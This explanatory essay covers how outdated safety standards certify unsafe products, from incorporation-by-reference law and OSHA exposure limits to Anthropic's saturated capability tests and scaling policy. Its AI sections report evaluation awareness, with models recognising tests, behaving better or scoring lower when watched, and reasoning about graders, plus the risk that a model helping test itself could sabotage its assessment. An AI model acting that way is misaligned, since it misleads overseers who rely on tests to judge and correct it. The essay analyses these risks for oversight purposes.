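# How compliance with outdated AI safety standards can certify unsafe systems

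## How a standard becomes a certificate, and how it goes out of date

A safety standard is a published document that sets requirements or test methods for a product, system or process. Standards exist for fuel tanks, protective boots, floor coverings, workplace management and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). A maker whose product meets a standard can often obtain a certificate, which regulators, buyers and courts may then treat as a sign that the product is safe, instead of each assessing it themselves. This is sensible as long as the test still separates dangerous products from the rest.

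A safety standard goes out of date when products change, or people learn more about the danger, and nobody revises the document. A new product may then pass a test designed for an older one even though nobody has examined its real hazards. The result is false assurance, which is confidence in safety that a passed test or a certificate does not justify. False assurance has caused documented harm in some older fields, including building safety. In AI, such harm is still mostly a possibility, but conditions favour it because developers replace their models within months and standards bodies work in cycles of years.

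### From the committee to the certificate

Private organisations write many of the technical standards that governments use. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), itself a private body, accredits these organisations and approves their work as American National Standards. Its rules allow anyone with a direct and material interest to take part, state a position, have the committee consider it, and appeal (ANSI, 2025). Each accredited organisation sorts committee members by interest, and must at least consider separate categories for producers, users and the general interest. For safety standards, no category customarily holds more than a third of the seats. Drafts go out for public comment, and the committee has to try to resolve each objection. A typical voting rule requires most members to vote and two-thirds of those voting to approve. Substantive changes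 require another round of public comment. These procedures protect against capture by one industry faction, but they take time, and the resulting text reflects what the participants knew and could agree on when they voted.

Somebody then has to check products against the standard. The Standards Council of Canada's *Guidelines for Incorporating Standards by Reference in Regulations* (2018) define this step, conformity assessment, as demonstrating that a product, service, process, system, person or body fulfils the requirements of a particular standard. The maker may check the product itself and sign a declaration, or pay an outside laboratory and a certification company. Accreditation bodies, such as the Council, vouch for the competence of the laboratories and certifiers.

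Nobody in the certification chain is responsible for checking whether the requirements still fit the hazard. The assessor compares a product with the standard, and a laboratory that runs an outdated test correctly has done everything its client hired it to do. The committee that wrote the test and, where the standard has legal force, the regulator that chose it are responsible for deciding whether the test is still worth running.

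A standard is voluntary until a law or a contract gives it force. Law does so in three main ways. The most direct is incorporation by reference, in which a regulator makes an outside document binding by citing it in a rule instead of copying its text. *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* (Bremer 2013) reported more than 9,500 such references to standards in the US Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of federal rules. The office that publishes the Code roughly estimated that printing all the incorporated material would make it six or seven times as long. The Standards Council of Canada found over 5,000 references in Canadian federal, provincial and territorial regulations. Regulators like incorporation because it gives them expertise they would otherwise have to build themselves. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference Handbook*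 (2023) adds that it saves taxpayers money and encourages competition.

A second way is the presumption of conformity. The law states a broad duty, and anyone who meets a named standard is presumed to have met that duty unless someone shows otherwise. The European Union's harmonised standards, including those for its AI Act, work this way. A third way is the safe harbour, which gives a legal defence or presumption to those who followed a named framework. Some US states have chosen this approach for AI.

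The harm an outdated standard causes depends on how the law uses it. Under incorporation by reference, a firm that departs from the old text breaks the law, even if it does so to be safer. Under a presumption or a safe harbour, the firm is free to use a different test. But a firm that runs a newer and harder test gets no more legal protection than a competitor that runs the old one, and it bears the extra cost and a higher chance of failing. An industry can therefore keep using the old test even though no firm is required to.

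### Fixed and moving references

A regulator that cites a standard must choose which edition applies. With a static reference, it cites one dated edition, and later editions have no legal effect until it amends the rule. With a dynamic reference, it cites whatever edition is current, so the legal requirement changes when the standard does. The wording of the two can differ by only a few words. A Canadian rule that storage tanks must meet "CAN/ULC-S603-14" is static because the last two digits specify the 2014 edition. If the drafter had left them out and written "as amended from time to time", the reference would have been dynamic.

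US federal agencies have no such choice. Title 1, part 51 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits each incorporation by reference to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included" (govinfo, 2018). Some state rules have the same limit. For example, an Illinois rule adopts federal and private documents as of a specified date and excludes later editions (Illinois General Assembly, *Incorporation by Reference*).

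Bremer, who studied the practice for a federal advisory body, defends the ban even though she regards outdated references as a danger to the public. She argues that people must be able to find out what the law requires on a given day. She also argues that an agency that has approved one edition of a standard has judged only that edition, and the next may serve the public less well. Finally, US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before the rule takes effect, and a reference that updated automatically would deny the public the chance to comment.

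Bremer's remaining reason is the nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional limit on how far Congress may hand its lawmaking power to others. The concern is greater when the recipient is a private committee. She draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Siegel, who argued that a static reference delegates nothing because the agency adopts existing text, whereas a dynamic reference does delegate, so courts would have to consider whether the delegation was lawful. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, took a similar position in 2011, explaining that it could not adopt "the latest editions" of standards without a new rulemaking because that would hand its authority to the organisations that write them.

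The Supreme Court has since decided a related case without answering this question. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* (2025) reports that on June 27, 2025, the Court voted 6–3 to uphold a system of telecommunications charges in which a private company assists the federal regulator. According to Emory Law's *SCOTUS Analysis*, the Court saw no constitutional problem in relying on a private body that stays in a subordinate role, so it did not decide whether private delegations fall under a special rule. That reasoning gives little support to dynamic reference, because a committee whose new editions all became federal law without further review would be hard to describe as subordinate to the agency.

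Canada began with much the same suspicion but reached a different result. Parliament's Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations had objected to dynamic references since the 1970s, and its *Second Report*, from its 2007 session, explains why. Parliament gives the power to make rules to a particular minister or board, who may not pass it on without clear permission. If a regulation adopts a document "as amended from time to time", the outside body that amends the document decides what the regulation requires.

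Government lawyers disagreed, citing constitutional cases in which the courts had allowed federal law to adopt provincial law as it changed, partly because Parliament could cancel the arrangement at any time and so had given up no power. The committee replied that those cases concerned the division of powers between two levels of government. It added that a regulator can amend any regulation, so by the same reasoning no regulator could ever be found to have passed on its power. The reply is strong, but the dispute was about whether regulators had permission to adopt outside rules as they changed, and Parliament could end it by granting that permission.

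The Government of Canada's *Incorporation by Reference in Regulations Act* (2015) gives regulators a general power to cite a document either as it stands on a particular date or "as it is amended from time to time". The provision was still in the Government of Canada's *Statutory Instruments Act* in June 2026. Kirkby's *Legislative Summary of Bill S-2* (2013) describes a safeguard in the bill that became the Act. With limited exceptions, a document that the regulator wrote itself may supply only details and only in a fixed edition, which apparently prevents the regulator from rewriting its own rules outside the normal procedure. Regulators must also keep the cited material accessible, and nobody can be penalized for breaching a requirement that was not accessible to them.

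The Standards Council of Canada recommends dynamic references for sectors whose technology is changing fast, since a static reference would soon be out of date. It prefers static references where the regulator wants one exact technical solution, or where the rule cites particular clauses or tables whose numbering may change. It also warns that regulators still need to monitor dynamic references, because the publisher may withdraw or replace the standard.

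It is hard to tell how well the Canadian approach works. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness before a parliamentary committee took the scarcity of court cases over almost 30 years as evidence that incorporation by reference was working well. That is weak evidence about safety, because such lawsuits test whether a reference is valid, and a standard can miss a new hazard for years without giving anyone a reason to challenge its validity. Under the American rule, an official looks at every change but some references will be out of date, while the Canadian power lets a regulator stay current only if it is willing to trust a committee it does not control.

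### Periodic review and the two delays

Standards bodies have rules for keeping their documents up to date. ANSI normally requires the organisation behind a standard to revise, reaffirm or withdraw it within five years. The organisation can ask for extensions, and the American Nuclear Society, which writes nuclear standards, says the first is typically three years and the second two. After ten years without action, approval expires automatically. An organisation may instead choose continuous maintenance, under which anyone can propose a change at any time and the committee must act on it by a documented schedule. A third option, for mature technology, drops the five-year cycle, but ANSI does not allow it for safety or health standards.

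European practice is similar. *Review of European Standards*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), provides for a review five years after publication, or sooner on request, but leaves standards shared with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for ISO to review. ISO aims to update its standards every five to seven years, according to Security Magazine's *Revisions released around internationally recognized information security standards*.

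These deadlines are less strict than they sound. A committee can satisfy the ANSI rule by reaffirming the standard, which means approving it again without changing its substance, and this restarts the review period. A twenty-year-old test may therefore have a current approval and comply with every rule on review. Sometimes that is appropriate, since old tests can still be good, but the date of the last review is poor evidence of how old the knowledge behind a standard is.

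Even a successful revision does not change a law that cites the earlier edition. The text of that edition remains law after the standards committee has replaced it. Kirkby, drawing on the legal writer John Mark Keyes, notes that this holds even if the publisher repeals the original. The Canadian parliamentary committee had an example in 2007, when the aviation safety regulations still required protective footwear to meet a standard dated 1984.

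A revised standard takes effect in law only after two delays. The first is the time a committee needs to write the revision. BSI, the British standards body, has published a timetable for revising ISO 45001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Planning comes first, followed by a draft for public review in 2026 and publication in January 2027 if all goes well. ISO updates usually take several years, according to Security Magazine. The second delay is the time a government needs to adopt the revision in law, which has no natural limit. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the advisory body for which Bremer did her research, explains in its 2011 recommendation that updating a reference can require a full round of public notice and comment, which takes a good deal of staff time, and that some agencies must by statute go through further steps. An update to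 a technical reference competes for that time with the agency's other work.

Bremer's example is OSHA, whose regulations in 2012 still referred to crane standards from the 1960s. Equipment on the market tends to follow the newest standard, so the main effect was that an employer with a safer modern crane could be in technical breach. Agencies can sometimes avoid this problem, for example by declining to penalise firms that follow a newer edition. An outdated standard is more dangerous when it allows something a newer edition would prohibit, since the firm that benefits has no reason to complain.

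No central office watches for either kind of error. In *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), the Office of the Federal Register responded to a petition asking it to check whether cited standards stayed online free of charge. The office said that continued monitoring of agency rules was well beyond its resources, and that only the agency that issued a regulation can amend it.

Dynamic reference, in which a law always refers to the current edition of a standard, removes the delay in updating the law but not the delay in revising the standard. The remaining delay matters for any technology that changes faster than a committee can revise its standards. If a new kind of product reaches the market every year and a revision takes three years, even the current edition will be about earlier products.

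### Three ways a standard ages

A standard can lose its value even if its text stays the same, most obviously when the systems it covers change. Suppose a committee designs a safety test for an AI program that only answers questions, and the test is a list of dangerous questions the program should refuse. Developers then build programs that also run software and spend money. A new program may pass by refusing every question on the list, even though its most important hazards now come from its actions, which the test doesn't cover.

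Makers can also learn to design for the test. They know from the published standard exactly what the assessor will measure and under what conditions, and a product that does well only under those conditions sells as well as one that does well everywhere. Even if nobody cheats, when engineers keep the design changes that improve the score and drop those that don't, after some years the score will have risen more than the safety it was meant to measure.

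The third way is that knowledge of the hazard improves, even if neither the product nor its maker's behaviour changes. Researchers find, for example, that a substance does harm at half the level previously thought tolerable, or that a fault engineers considered harmless leads to accidents. Products that passed the test before such a discovery were already dangerous, and they passed because the test's criteria were wrong.

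A hypothetical example shows how much an outdated test can matter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and a test passes every safe system and fails 90% of the unsafe ones. Then 820 systems pass, of which 20, or 2.4%, are unsafe. Now suppose a newer kind of system replaces these, again with 200 unsafe in 1,000, and the same test still passes every safe system but fails only 30% of the unsafe ones. Then 940 pass, of which 140, or 14.9%, are unsafe. The certificate has not changed, but a buyer who relies on it is about six times as likely to get an unsafe system.

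More generally, if a share *u* of systems is unsafe and the test catches a share *c* of those unsafe systems, the unsafe share of the systems that pass is *u*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *uc*). As *c* falls to zero, this share rises to *u*, here 20%, at which point a certified system is no safer on average than one picked at random. Real tests also fail some safe systems, which would change the figures, but the unsafe share would still rise as *c* fell.

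Makers who learn to fit the test can produce the same fall from 90% to 30%. Better knowledge of the hazard instead raises the number of systems known to be unsafe. Suppose the test performs as before, but research shows that 100 of the 800 systems thought safe are dangerous. All 100 had passed, so 120 of the 820 systems that passed are unsafe, rather than 20.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 systems | Test as designed | Newer systems, or makers who fit the test | Hazard better understood |
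|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Unsafe systems that fail | 180 | 60 | 180 |
| All systems that pass | 820 | 940 | 820 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 20 | 140 | 120 |
| Unsafe share of passes | 2.4% | 14.9% | 14.6% |

In the middle column, failures drop from 180 to 60, so the industry appears to be getting safer. A regulator who still believed that the test caught 90% of unsafe systems would infer from the 60 failures that there were about 67 unsafe systems, and that only about seven of them had passed. In fact, 140 unsafe systems had passed. In the last column, the test results do not change at all. A regulator who sees only passes and failures therefore cannot detect any of the three kinds of ageing, and may mistake one of them for progress. Evidence of ageing has to come from accidents, from measurements under conditions the standard does not prescribe, or from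 new research into the hazard.

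## Dangerous-capability tests that newer AI models outgrew

Safety tests for the most capable AI models can go out of date in about a year. The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic sets the requirements of this standard, tests its own models against them and decides on the result, work that a committee, a laboratory and a regulator would normally divide.

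### How a low score cleared a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in effect from May 2025 to February 2026, relied on capability thresholds, which were predefined levels of ability beyond which existing safeguards would no longer be enough. It grouped safeguards into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For instance, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons required ASL-3, which includes protection against misuse and against theft of the model by non-state attackers.

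By early 2026 Anthropic's strongest models already had ASL-3 protection, and the open question was whether they had reached the next thresholds. For autonomous research, the threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. For weapons, it was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme.

Nobody can test for these abilities directly without great expense or danger, so Anthropic used easier tasks that any model above the threshold should be able to do. A model that failed them was presumably below the threshold, which was evidence that stronger safeguards were not yet necessary. Anthropic called this a rule-out. Passing the tasks doesn't show that a model is above the threshold, just as swimming a length of a pool doesn't show that someone can swim the English Channel.

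A low score is convincing only if the tester tried to get a high one. Anthropic ran its autonomy tests 30 times, usually counted the best result, and where necessary used versions of the model without safety training so that refusals would not lower the score. Its policy also required it to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Under such a rule, an outgrown test should lead to more safeguards rather than false assurance.

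### The tests that Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew

The tests reached their limit with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its test results, lists tests that had become saturated, meaning that systems score too high for the tests to tell them apart or rule out dangerous capabilities. The table gives the main autonomy results.

| Autonomy test | Level at which the test stops ruling out | Claude Opus 4.6 |
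|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level computer code | 100× | 190× with standard tools, 427× with experimental ones |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Training a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two variants |
| Building software that improves a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Small research projects like those of Anthropic's staff | 0.6 | 0.6124 |
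| Forecasting, hard variant (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 65.83% |
| Hard software repairs | 22.5 of 45 | 21.24 of 45 |

The model scored below the mark on the last three tests, but Anthropic concluded that most of its automated autonomy tests no longer gave useful evidence, and it expected to stop running them. It called the case for ruling out the research threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

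The first row also shows that a test result depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The same model went from a 190× speedup to 427× because engineers changed its scaffold. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300×. A customer may build a better scaffold after the developer has finished testing.

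In cybersecurity, Anthropic had never set a formal threshold, but it declared all its current tests saturated. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, Opus 4.6 solved 93% on a single attempt, up from 79% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and nearly every challenge at least once in 30 attempts. It also solved all 13 of Anthropic's web challenges. "Saturated" fits some of the other tests less well, since the model solved five of seven challenges that required breaking into a remote server and scored 66% on the CyberGym benchmark. But Anthropic's staff had also seen the model do things that none of these tests measured, including some they had not expected until later.

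Newer models had also outgrown most of the automated biology tests, so Anthropic relied on experts and on trials with human participants. In one trial, scientists with doctorates planned the reconstruction of a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical errors in each plan. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning, but after consulting experts it lowered that threshold to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. The change did not affect the verdict, because participants who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, but it had four days for the task instead of three, so comparing the two averages is a poor way to tell whether the newer model was less helpful.

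A high score on an outgrown test is almost no evidence of danger. To take invented figures, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being above a threshold, and models above it always score high. If only 10% of models below the threshold also score high, a high score raises the chance to about 53%. Once 90% of models below the threshold score high, it raises the chance only to about 11%. Anthropic had this problem with Opus 4.6. Its tests gave almost no reason to think the model was above the threshold, and no longer gave any good reason to think it was below.

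### A survey of 16 staff

For autonomous research, Anthropic relied mainly on asking 16 of its technical staff whether, with better scaffolding and tools, Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Some of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this view, such as that the model probably couldn't manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five, concluded that they had either misread the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met it.

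Surveying staff was reasonable because they had used the model on long, untidy projects that no fixed test covers. They estimated that it had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, but said that it struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large bodies of code. In addition to the survey, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, meant to meet the standard that would have applied had the model crossed the research threshold. The other requirement at that threshold, ASL-3 security, was already in place. The company therefore largely acted as though the rule-out for autonomy had failed. It did not move to ASL-4 for biological weapons, although it admitted that the rule-out there was less clear than it would have liked.

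METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). That section, published in February 2026, relied on the same survey. METR was most critical of the survey's answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring.

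METR also doubted that people can judge well how AI affects their own work, having run controlled trials on the subject. It thought the wording might have encouraged low answers, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic had followed up only with the staff whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the result in the same direction, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure. METR (2026) noted in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had also miscounted the answers. One of the five re-contacted employees had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this as a negative answer, so the correct total was 15 out of 16.

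Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, and METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see the reasoning. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Its confidence came from its own evaluations and from months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. The conclusion was therefore probably correct, but some of the best evidence for it appeared only after the release that the testing was supposed to inform.

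The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it wants to avoid such vetoes in future.

Outside evaluators have the same problem with their own tests. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary, the most capable agents essentially saturated METR's main benchmark for the length of tasks AI can complete. Outside evidence settled the matter for Opus 4.6, but it may be harder to produce for its successors.

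### A standard that its author can rewrite

Anthropic had trouble with fixed tests long before Opus 4.6. The first version of the policy specified placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy. In 2024 the company replaced them with tests it considered stronger. It later acknowledged that, on one reading, the policy required it to amend the text first, so it may have breached the policy by adopting better tests. The next version, in October 2024, did not name the tests in advance. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

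Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in the month Opus 4.6 was released. Anthropic now considered it "overly rigid" to list the exact safeguards that future models would need, and instead described what a developer should be able to argue convincingly. It replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with a new one, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model above the new threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

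Version 3.0 also weakened Anthropic's promise, for reasons unrelated to outdated tests. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, welcomes the added transparency and prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It also warns that the new reports still rely largely on the company's own word, and that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

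Four more versions had followed by July, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. No standards committee could work at that speed. But a company that can update its own standard in weeks can also move a threshold just as a model approaches it, and the revision of May 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which has happened. The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons had covered models able to "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, with damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model must therefore be more capable to meet the new threshold, although the potential damage can be smaller.

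Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes this as a clarification that would not have changed any earlier verdict. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives some reason to doubt that. It reports that Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models might provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors yet did not meet the new threshold. Significant uplift sounds much like the old threshold, although the old one also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19.

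### Clearing a model by comparison

Now that its tests are saturated, Anthropic relies more on comparisons between models. The change began with Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic did not release to the public. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of third-party notes on that model's card, Anthropic began to put less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk. When Opus 4.8 followed in May 2026, Anthropic found that its abilities fell between those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and concluded that the new model did not change the existing assessment of automated research. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also refers to more capable models, and its *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Claude Fable 5.

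If a stronger model has been assessed as safe enough, a weaker one usually will be too, provided the assessment was right and the weaker model is weaker at the dangerous task itself, not just on average. How a company releases a model also matters. Anthropic made Opus 4.8 generally available, unlike Mythos Preview, so it had to consider additional risks, including that the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within governments.

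An undetected error can also pass from one assessment to the next. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 about as well behaved as Mythos Preview, and then found Claude Mythos 5 similar to Opus 4.8. It inferred that Fable 5 would behave like Mythos 5 because the two share the same underlying model. Later, it compared Opus 5 with Fable 5. Anthropic ran new tests at most of these steps, so its conclusions do not rest on comparison alone. But if its methods miss some kind of misbehaviour, they will probably miss it in every model, and each model will appear as safe as the one before it.

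The strongest model cannot be compared with a stronger one. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a model that advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. In such cases, more depends on the safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.8 card that where its safeguards keep the risk low, it may put less effort into determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. The newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, has such safeguards. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes filters that send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models.

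This kind of assurance holds only while the filters work. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, the company revised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. Even frequent reports now go out of date quickly. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the August report covered events only up to mid-July, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

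### Tests that a model can recognise

Saturation produces high scores, so it cannot wrongly clear a model when only low scores count as reassuring. A misleadingly low score can wrongly clear a model, and one possible cause is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may change its behavior. A model that held back on a test of dangerous abilities would seem less capable than it is. On a test of conduct, it would seem better behaved than it is, like a car tuned to pass its emissions test, though this could happen without any engineer intending it.

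A simple calculation shows how much recognising tests could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *b* of ordinary situations, recognises a share *a* of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers will then see misbehaviour in a share *b*(1 − *a*) of their tests. If *b* is 5% and *a* is 80%, they see it in 1% of tests. If a successor misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but recognises 95% of tests, they see it in 0.5%, half the earlier rate, even though the successor misbehaves twice as often outside tests.

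Testers therefore need to know *a*, which is hard to measure. They can count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but the model may recognise one without writing it down. For both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers also tried to suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and observed how the model behaved. If a model misbehaves more when this activity is suppressed, recognition may have been hiding the misbehaviour. Anthropic reported "some concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8, along with a tendency to reason about how a grader would score its answers. The effects on behaviour appeared modest.

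The Opus 4.6 card also includes a March 2026 correction to the model's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and refers readers to an article on evaluation awareness. In the version of the test that used several copies of the model together, Anthropic had found 11 answers that the model reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and repeated those questions, the model still got eight right. The score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, but a small effect on a research test does not show that the effect on tests of conduct is small.

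METR (2026) separately reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns was that the model's awareness of being evaluated could weaken assessments of its conduct. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic declined to guarantee that it could always rule out sabotage, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

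Models are also becoming part of the testing process. Anthropic's staff were short of time, so they used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. The company saw no significant risk in this case because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but it acknowledged that a model with such goals could interfere with its own assessment.

### If a law had fixed the old tests

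Nobody has traced any harm to Anthropic's outgrown tests, and the public knows about the problem because the company disclosed it. That might have been different if, in May 2025, a legislature had copied Anthropic's autonomy tests into a statute that required no further safeguards for models scoring below the listed levels.

The effect would have depended on how the rule was written. If a model had to stay below the limit on every test, Opus 4.6 would have failed, and Anthropic would have had to add stronger safeguards for a risk that METR considered very low. That would have been an expensive false alarm rather than false assurance, and developers would have had a fair case for raising the limits.

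A statute that relied on a single test could have done more damage. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic considered a model below both research thresholds if it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic tested this with the set of 45 hard software repairs and a limit of 22.5. Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24, so the statute would have cleared it by little more than one repair. Anthropic had by then moved on to harder tests, but a company that wanted only to comply could have stopped at the repairs, with no staff survey or sabotage report.

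Later models might have passed too. Opus 4.5 had done about as well as Opus 4.6 on the same repairs. On the full set of 500 problems, Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, even though Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead on other research tasks. The two may have been equally good at repairing software. But if some of the remaining problems have faulty descriptions or marking, scores could stay just under the limit however capable models become, and the statute would keep clearing them.

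The statute would also have contained nothing on hacking, for which Anthropic had set no threshold. Yet the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of a judgement about cyber risk, not because its policy required it. Under the statute, a developer could have released such a model and truthfully said it had passed every test the law required. The developer would also have had little reason to publish doubts about those tests, since its legal protection would have depended on passing them.

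## US workplace exposure limits fixed in law since 1971

In 1971 the United States made several hundred existing limits on chemicals in workplace air legally binding, and most have not changed since. No law has yet frozen an AI test in this way, but these limits show what can happen when the law keeps an old version of a safety threshold that its authors continue to revise.

Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970 and wanted OSHA, the new workplace regulator, to have enforceable rules quickly. Section 6(a) of the Act gave the agency two years to adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards without public comment or hearings. OSHA could leave out a standard only if adopting it would not make workers safer.

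OSHA used this power to issue about 425 permissible exposure limits, according to the court opinion in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (Justia). Each caps the amount of a substance in the air, usually as an average over an eight-hour shift. OSHA took most of the limits from existing government-contractor rules, which had in turn taken them from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of workplace-health specialists. Others came from the American Standards Association, the forerunner of ANSI.

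ACGIH updates its list every year, but the old values remain in law. The association does not intend its values as legal standards. OSHA explains that ACGIH considers only health, and believes regulators should weigh cost and technical feasibility before making a value binding. Section 6(a) allowed OSHA to make the values binding without weighing either.

Section 6(b), which governs most later changes, is far more demanding. OSHA must publish a proposal, take comments and hold a hearing if anyone asks for one. If someone sues, the agency needs "substantial evidence" for its decision, a tougher test than most regulators face. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court added that OSHA must first show that a substance poses a significant risk at current exposure levels. The Court suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant. OSHA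 must also show that each affected industry has the technology and the money to comply. OSHA had to meet all these requirements to replace even one of the 1971 limits, which it had adopted without meeting any of them.

### The 1989 update and the court that struck it down

By 1988 OSHA had completed only 24 standards for individual substances. It calculated that reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades at that rate, so it proposed to deal with more than 400 at once. To keep the job manageable, it included only substances for which ACGIH recommended a new or stricter limit.

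The final rule of January 1989 covered 428 substances. It lowered the limits for 212, set first limits for 164 and did not lower the limits for the other 52. About 90% of the limits matched ACGIH's figures. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year. OSHA (1993) later noted that it had not considered 168 other substances in the same tables for this update.

Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of trade unions, both sued. The industry groups argued that OSHA had too little evidence for so many limits. The AFL-CIO argued that the limits were too weak and that four years was too long to give employers to comply. On July 7, 1992, a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck down the entire rule.

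The judges agreed that OSHA could cover many substances in one rule, use ACGIH's list to choose them and rely on ACGIH's research. They also agreed that the health effects were serious enough to regulate. But they held that each limit needed its own evidence and explanation, which OSHA had not provided. For most substances, OSHA had summarised a few studies and declared the risk significant, without estimating how many workers would become ill or explaining why the studies supported the limit it chose. It had cited no studies for welding fumes from aluminium or mist from vegetable oil.

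OSHA had also set some limits well below the lowest level at which studies had found harm. Scientists often add such a safety margin because small studies can miss an effect, but OSHA had not explained how it chose the size of each margin. The court also faulted the limits for two carcinogens as too lenient. OSHA estimated that the new limits would still allow 3.7 extra deaths per 1,000 workers from carbon tetrachloride and 40 per 1,000 from vinyl bromide. Its only explanation for not setting them lower was a lack of time and resources.

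The judges used perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, to show what was wrong with OSHA's feasibility analysis. OSHA had compared the cost to dry cleaners with the sales and profits of the whole personal services sector, which includes funeral homes, barbers and photography studios. This must have made the burden on dry cleaners look much smaller than it was. OSHA had also not analysed the effect on industrial degreasing, the solvent's other major use.

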